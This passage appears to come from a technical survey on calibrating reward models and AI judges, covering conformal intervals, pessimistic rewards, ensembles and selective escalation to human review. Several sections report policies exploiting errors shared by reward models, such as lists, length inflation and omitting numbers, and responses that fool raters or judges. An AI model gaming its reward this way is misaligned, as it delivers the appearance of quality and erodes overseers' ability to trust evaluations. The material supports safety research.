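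| Reported probability | After dividing by T = 2 | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.604 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.75 |

The calibration error falls from 0.065 to 0.009. The refinement part of the Brier score stays at 0.234, because the correction moves every pair in a bin together. The correction also cannot change which response the model scores higher, or the order of pairs from least to most certain. If a model reports 0.9 for both factual questions and poems, and the right figures are 0.9 for factual questions and 0.5 for poems, temperature scaling can only lower both to 0.7.

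The developer should apply T to the reported probabilities and leave the scores used in policy training unchanged, because rescaling them would change how far the policy moves from the reference model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that turning a single score into the probability that a response is correct requires a separate calibration layer. If the layer's only input is the score, it gives equal scores the same probability whatever the prompt, but training on comparisons does not ensure that equal scores mean the same thing across prompts. *Poolwise* reports that differences between prompts account for 57% of the variance in the scores of one reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, but only 2% of the variance in human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2's training data.

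The counterpart for variances multiplies every reported variance by the average scaled squared error on held-out ratings, the factor that minimises the Gaussian likelihood loss. In the example with two groups, this doubles the reports of 0.5 and 2 to the correct values of 1 and 4. It leaves the constant report of 2.5 unchanged, because the average scaled squared error for that report is already 1. The reversed reports of 4 and 1 become 8.5 and 2.1, which pass the overall test but are still in the wrong order.

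Levi and colleagues applied this correction to a network that locates objects in photographs. Its standard deviations were 10% to 20% too small for each of the four quantities it predicted. Rescaling cut the errors on their summary measure from 12.6–25.4% to 4.7–8.4%. They fitted the factor on one set of images and measured the result on another, as any correction requires.

### Conformal intervals

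Split conformal prediction produces an interval that contains a new rating with at least a chosen probability, whatever the shape of the distribution. It works after training and leaves the model as it is, as *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which applies it to AI judges, points out. A common version has four steps:

1. Set aside n rated responses that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, divide the absolute error of the score by the reported standard deviation.
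3. Sort these scaled errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the acceptable share of misses.
4. For a new response, report the score plus or minus that number times the reported standard deviation.

Suppose the nine scaled errors in a calibration set are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.6. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 1.7. A response with a score of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an interval from 2.55 to 4.25, which contains the marks 3 and 4. With a standard deviation of 1, the interval would run from 1.7 to 5.1 and contain every mark from 2 to 5.

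The guarantee holds because, if the new response comes from the same source as the nine calibration responses, its scaled error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It is therefore one of the eight smallest with probability 0.8. For 95% coverage, k would be 10, which exceeds the number of calibration responses, so the interval would be infinite.

This 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over responses. A developer's actual coverage typically differs from the target by about 12 percentage points with nine calibration responses, and by about 1.3 points with a thousand. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which aimed for 90% coverage of human ratings, likewise found that coverage approached the target and became steadier as the calibration set grew. Adjusting the ends of the intervals to the marks on the rating scale improved coverage further.

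Coverage can differ widely between groups even when the average is right. In the earlier example, the two groups have variances of 1 and 4, and the model reports 2.5 for both. If ratings are normally distributed, an interval that covers 80% of all ratings covers 94% in the first group and 66% in the second. If the developer knows the groups, calibrating each one separately restores 80% coverage in both, but this requires collecting enough ratings for each.

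Conformal prediction cannot correct a bad ordering either. Levi and colleagues gave a model random standard deviations, then recalibrated its distributions with an earlier method. The recalibrated intervals had almost exactly the right coverage at every level, even though their widths were unrelated to the true uncertainty. Conformal intervals built on random standard deviations would also have the right average coverage.

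Pan and colleagues aim for more than average coverage. Their reward model reports quantiles, which divide the scale into bands that should each contain the same share of ratings. Calibration finds how many adjacent bands an interval must include, and each new response gets the narrowest interval with that many bands. They prove that coverage approaches the target for almost every individual response, but the proof assumes that the quantiles converge to the true ones and that the distribution of ratings for each response has a single peak. The first assumption is what a developer wants to test, and the second fails for responses that people either love or hate. Their proof of average coverage also assumes that wider intervals contain the narrower ones, which may not hold when there are two peaks.

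All these corrections depend on new data resembling the held-out data, a condition that weakens once a policy trains against the reward model.

### From symptom to cause

The pattern of a failed test often identifies the loss or the labels responsible.

| Symptom | Usual cause | Does rescaling repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities too extreme at every level | Majority labels, or memorised single votes | Largely, if the held-out labels are individual votes |
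| Low calibration error but a Brier score near 0.25 | Labels with little signal, or features that miss what raters care about | No |
| Probabilities match votes but look too cautious against an answer key | Votes standing in for correctness | Partly, if the held-out labels record correctness |
| Variance near zero for every response | Squared error or Bradley-Terry loss on sampled scores | No |
| Variance fits the training ratings but is far too small for new ones | Gaussian likelihood loss on memorised ratings | Partly |
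| Variance right overall but wrong by group | Variance output limited to features learned for the mean, or too strong a penalty on it | Only with a factor for each group |
| Variance larger than half the squared difference between raters | Gaussian likelihood loss, which counts errors in the mean | No |
| Variance about a third of half the squared difference between raters | Labels that average three raters' marks | Only if the means are accurate and raters independent |
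| Variances differ between training runs while preference probabilities agree | Comparisons without ratings or quality labels | No |
| Reported ignorance does not fall with more data | Evidential loss with a fixed penalty | No |
| Reported ignorance stays low on unfamiliar prompts while errors rise | Ensemble members that make the same mistakes | No |
| Judge states nearly 100% confidence in every verdict | Reward for correct verdicts alone, or a reward linear in the confidence | Only on average |
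| Judge writes unreadable verdicts with zero confidence | Correctness minus log loss as a single reward | No |

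## Relying on the reported uncertainty in policy training and human review

Developers use a reward model's uncertainty in two main ways. During policy training, they lower the reward of responses with uncertain scores, so that the policy gains less from the reward model's errors. When they use a reward model or an AI judge to evaluate responses, they accept its confident judgments and send the other cases to people or a stronger model. Both uses can fail even if the uncertainty estimates passed every test on held-out data, because policy training changes which responses the model scores, and a confident score can reflect a mistake that all raters make.

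### The pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a lowered reward by imagining an adversary. The reward model reports a distribution p for the score r of one response. The adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible, but pays β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

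minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

Raising Q(r) slightly changes this total at the rate r + β log(Q(r)/p(r)) + β. At the minimum the rate must be the same for every r, or the adversary could gain by moving probability from one score to another. This gives

Q(r) proportional to p(r) × e^(−r/β)

so the adversary shifts weight towards low scores. Putting this Q back into the total cancels the average of r and leaves

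pessimistic reward = −β log [average of e^(−r/β) under p]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average in the brackets is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the pessimistic reward is

μ − σ²/(2β)

Suppose ten reward models score a suspicious response. Eight give it 2 and the other two give it −2, so the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
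|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

The result is close to the mean when β is large and approaches the lowest score when β is small. Averaging an ensemble and taking its minimum are therefore the two extremes of one formula, though developers had used them as separate rules of thumb. For a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus a multiple of the variance. At β = 0.25, that version gives −3.92, which is below every member's score, because these ten scores are far from normally distributed.

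Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's objective, so the developer has no extra number to tune. They acknowledge this is a simplification, since how far the policy may move and how much to distrust the reward model are different questions. The variance also has to be accurate, but its typical relative error is 71% with five ensemble members and still 32% with twenty.

The variance used in the penalty must also reflect possible errors in the reward model, but a variance output trained on ratings mostly measures disagreement among raters. If seven in ten raters give a response a 5 and three give it a 1, its mean is 3.8 and its variance is 3.36, so with β = 1 its pessimistic reward is 2.12. A dull response that everyone rates 3 has no variance, so its reward stays at 3 and it scores higher. Some developers may want a policy that avoids dividing people, but this penalty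 doesn't protect against errors in the reward model.

### Stretching the scores can change the winner

The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, which comparisons don't determine in a Gaussian reward model. The table shows the pessimistic reward with β = 1 for two responses, before and after halving their means and standard deviations.

| Response | Mean | Variance | Pessimistic reward | Mean, halved | Variance after halving | Pessimistic reward after halving |
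|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.69 |

B wins on the original scale and A wins on the halved one, although raters prefer A with probability 0.62 in both versions. Multiplying the rewards by a factor multiplies their mean by that factor and their variance by its square, so A wins whenever the factor is below two thirds. Halving the scale has the same effect on the ranking as doubling β. So although a coefficient of 1/(2β) appears to need no tuning, its effect on the ranking depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards.

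Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean avoids the reversal within a prompt, because means and standard deviations shrink together. However, making the penalty comparable across prompts still requires ratings or anchor labels.

The arbitrary constants in an ensemble's scores cause a related problem. Suppose one member scores A at 2 and B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 3. B has the higher minimum score, 1 to 0. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores changes none of its preferences, but A now has the higher minimum, 2 to 1, because both minimums come from the first member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that minimums and medians are meaningless unless training fixes these constants.

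### The winning score is usually too high

Even an accurate variance can be misleading when a response is chosen for having the highest score. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normal, with a standard deviation that it reports correctly. For a randomly chosen response, the true quality is within one standard deviation of the score 68% of the time. For the top-scored response, this happens only when all 16 errors are below one standard deviation, which has a probability of 0.841 to the power of 16, or about 6%.

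On average, the top-scoring response's score is 1.8 standard deviations too high. A 95% interval contains that response's true quality only 67% of the time, and this falls to 20% with 64 responses.

Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way. The optimal policy weights each response by e^(score/β). If a large group of responses has the same true quality μ and independent normal scoring errors with variance σ², the average weight over the errors is e^(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The group therefore gets as much probability as if its reward were μ + σ²/(2β). With σ² = 2 and β = 1, these responses receive a one-point bonus just for being hard to score.

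The pessimistic reward subtracts exactly this bonus, which justifies the formula better than assuming an adversary does. But the subtraction helps only between groups. Within the group, the policy still favours the responses with the largest errors, and the responses it writes score σ²/β too high on average, which is two points here. If every response has the same variance, the penalty is constant and doesn't change the policy.

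A Bayesian posterior with a correct prior stays calibrated even for a response selected for its high score. Suppose true qualities vary with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the scores. The posterior mean for each response is then half its score, measured from the average. The best of 16 scores averages 2.5, and the true quality of that response averages 1.25, as the posterior mean predicts. Learning that a response scored highest doesn't change its posterior, which already takes the score into account. A developer who wants the best average quality should therefore choose the response with the highest posterior mean and subtract nothing for uncertainty.

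But if the developer had assumed that true qualities vary with a standard deviation of 3, the winner's posterior mean would be 2.25, which is one point too high. So the reply depends on reward models having a good prior, which is doubtful. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that it is hard to assign a prior to a model that gives each response one score, because comparisons never determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. They instead use a model that scores pairs of responses.

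That removes the constant, but the larger difficulty remains that a prior built from random starting points or normally distributed weights may not suit the responses a policy writes after thousands of training steps.

The developer can test for this by asking people to rate the winning response for a few hundred prompts and repeating the coverage test on those responses alone. In best-of-N sampling, these rated responses are also a valid calibration set for conformal intervals, as long as the policy, the reward model and N stay the same. During reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so the developer has to keep collecting new ratings.

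### Ensembles in policy training

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported an early, encouraging result. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models. The researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement. They then optimised a policy against single models and against ensembles of five, and scored the results with the large model.

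In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the ensemble's minimum or subtracting its variance showed no reward hacking, while taking its mean led to hacking when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced hacking but prevented it only with a small Kullback-Leibler penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large to prevent hacking, which made the policy noticeably worse.

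This set-up suits ensembles because the labels were reversed at random, so the raters made no systematic mistake that every member could learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found clearer limits to ensembles. They pre-trained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pre-training seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

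Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members had different pre-training. On a summarisation task with best-of-N sampling, policies beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of an ensemble whose members shared the same pre-training, and 90% with the mean of one whose members had different pre-training. Subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean made little difference, and the mean alone was usually the best option or close to it. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors, not from using the reported uncertainty.

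During reinforcement learning, the policy also learned to exploit errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of responses in a chat assistant's preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

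An ensemble's disagreement can't reveal errors that all its members share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 1 and an individual part with variance 0.25. An ensemble of five will report a variance of about 0.25, but the squared error of its mean will average 1.05. Adding members can't bring that average below 1, and the reported variance will stay at about 0.25. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

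### Other ways to use the variance in training

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates the danger of ignoring uncertainty with a choice among three options. The worst option has the least certain reward estimate, which is sometimes by far the highest. A policy that followed the estimates alone did worse than choosing at random in 39% of simulations, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also took their variances into account.

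Their training method leaves the reward alone. It multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the reported variance, so the policy moves least where scores are uncertain. (The paper also gives a formula for the optimal policy, with weights of e^(score/(β × variance)). This can't be right as written, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes the formula's policy but not the best one.)

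For each of seven combinations of policy and reward model, 80 policies were trained with this method and 80 with the ordinary penalty. Average reward did not differ significantly between the two. In every combination, a policy was less likely to end up below the starting policy with this method than with the ordinary penalty. The chance fell from 29% to 5% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the weakest.

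Two features of the experiments limit what we can conclude from these numbers. First, in six of the seven combinations, a language model stated a range for each response. Training drew the reward at random from that range, and the evaluation treated its midpoint as the true reward, so the reported variance was correct by construction. Second, the results may be steadier only because the new penalty is stronger. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times the ordinary one, and a policy that hardly changes will also have steady results. The experiments compared the method only with ordinary training and the starting policy, not with a uniformly stronger penalty.

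Pan and colleagues apply the uncertainty later, when standard GRPO turns a group's scores into credits. In their example, a concise and useful response scores 8, and a long one full of buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean score is 9, so standard GRPO gives the useful response a credit of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

Their remedy treats the width of each response's conformal interval as a measure of noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores and calls the remainder the signal, S. The credit for a response with noise variance n then becomes

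S / (S + n) × (score − group mean) / √S

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long response and 4 for the other three. The scores have a variance of about 44 and their average noise variance is 28, so S is 16. The long response's credit falls from 1.66 to 0.38. But the useful response's credit also falls, from −0.15 to −0.20, because the formula still compares it with a mean that the long response inflated. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the mean would correct this.

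The method also appears to convert interval width to noise incorrectly. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but the method divides the full width by 1.645, which makes every noise variance four times too large. Because the intervals describe where a new rating will fall, they widen both when raters disagree about a response and when the model can't score it reliably.

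The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments test only the reward model, and the paper leaves most of the evaluation in policy training to future work. Each method was scored on the half of the responses it was most certain about. On HelpSteer, the paper's model had an error of 0.387, only slightly below the best alternative's 0.396. On two other datasets, the errors were 0.383 against 0.403 and 0.013 against 0.042. The paper emphasises R², the share of variance explained, which rose from 0.527 to 0.543 on HelpSteer. R² is hard to compare here because the methods picked different halves, and some halves contain more varied ratings than others.

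The evidence that honest uncertainty protects a policy is still indirect. Sun and colleagues' overlap penalty and Fang and colleagues' anchored variances also delayed the policies' deterioration, but in those experiments, as in all the ones above, other models rather than people judged the results.

### Which cases to pass on

Xu and colleagues use a reward model that compares two responses directly and also reports an uncertainty score, which grows with the pair's distance from the training data. Pairs that score above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and stronger language model. The score leaves out rater disagreement, which a second judge can't remove.

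The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when the same number of pairs went to the stronger judge, chosen by uncertainty or at random.

| Benchmark | Share passed on | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
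| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reported ignorance clearly identifies pairs on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. Using it to choose which pairs go to a second judge also improved policy training in most comparisons, though the differences were small. When about 18% of pairs were chosen this way, the policy's win rate on a set of difficult prompts was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% with no second judge.

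Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human raters and adding their labels to the training data. This would also give the reward model examples of what the policy currently writes. But one rater's vote resolves only part of the uncertainty. If a pair's preference probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, one vote reduces its variance from 0.04 to about 0.032 on average.

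### Selective judging with a guarantee

A developer who wants to rely on an AI judge may care less about learning from hard cases than about the error rate on the cases the judge decides. Setting the threshold at a stated confidence of 90% doesn't ensure 90% agreement with people, because most judges are overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold from data instead:

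1. Collect a few hundred comparisons with human labels.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and count how often people disagree with the verdicts the judge would give.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold step by step and stop before that limit exceeds the target.

If the target is at most 10% disagreement and the limit has 90% confidence, a threshold that accepts 200 cases passes with up to 14 disagreements, or 7%. The gap between 7% and 10% allows for the chance that the sample understates the true disagreement rate. The chosen threshold will meet the target on new cases from the same source for at least 90% of the samples a developer might draw.

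The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but with a poor measure the judge is allowed to decide only a few cases. To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on one dataset, this cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

They also arranged three judges in order of cost, so that a case moves to a stronger model when a cheaper one is unsure. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with the human label 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the three judges decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 repetitions. In a million comparisons, this would leave about 370,000 for people. These judges are old now, and stronger ones should be able to decide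 more cases.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that lets the judge decide more cases. For a target error rate of 10%, each correct verdict on the labelled sample adds 0.1 to a total, each error subtracts 0.9, and a threshold passes if the total is at least 1. With 200 accepted cases, this permits 19 errors, compared with 14 under Jung and colleagues' rule. However, the 10% limit holds only on average over possible samples, so an unlucky developer may get a threshold with a higher error rate.

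Their confidence measure averages the judge's probabilities for each pair across both orders. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so the case counts as uncertain. The table shows the results on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons, with a target of 10%.

| Judge | Error rate with no abstention | Error rate with a plain confidence threshold | Error rate with the new rule | Cases decided under the new rule |
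|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 26.9% | 25.1% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 21.7% | 20.0% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24.5% | 18.4% | 9.8% | 54.3% |

Stricter targets are expensive. At 5%, the Llama judge could decide only 7.2% of these cases and the smallest judge 1.8%.

Later work mostly tries to leave fewer cases undecided or to cover more kinds of judgement. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain cases a second way before the judge abstains. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several experts for open-ended dialogue, with optional human review of the cases that remain undecided. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantees from pairs to larger sets of responses.

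All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on responses from some chatbots and tested them on responses from others, and the target still held in more than 90% of repetitions. A policy trained against the judge is a harder test, because training steers it towards responses that the judge confidently gets wrong. Badshah and colleagues say that such strategic behaviour may weaken their guarantee.

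Undecided cases also tend to be ones that people find hard. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per case, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases the judges decided, compared with 81.5% on the rest. Sending an undecided case to one person therefore often replaces the judge's doubt with a single opinion. A small panel is better, and its split votes are worth keeping as training data.

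### When every rater makes the same mistake

Suppose a response contains a subtle error, and 95% of raters miss it and prefer the response to a correct one. An honest reward model reports a preference probability of 0.95. Its estimate of rater disagreement is low because raters do agree, and its uncertainty from limited data is also low if it was trained on many similar pairs. It passes a calibration test on new votes, and comparing two votes on the same pair reveals no error in its estimate. A pessimistic reward subtracts almost nothing for uncertainty. A selective judge accepts the case, and its guarantee holds because it is a guarantee of agreement with people.

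When raters share a mistake, no loss can make the reward model's reported uncertainty reflect it, because a loss only rewards accurately predicting the labels. Collecting more votes makes the model more certain of the mistake, and training on majority labels exaggerates that certainty further. Policy training makes such cases more common, because a policy gets the same reward for a response that fools every rater as for one that deserves its score.

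Shared mistakes are easier to detect with labels from a better source, such as an expert with enough time, a program that runs the code, or a reference answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for calibrating a judge's uncertainty against the most reliable oversight available. Careful review is too expensive for every case, and choosing cases by reported uncertainty would miss those in which everybody is confidently wrong. The developer should therefore reserve part of the review budget for a random sample of confident cases. If 2% of these cases contain a shared mistake, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reviewers must still be able to recognise it.
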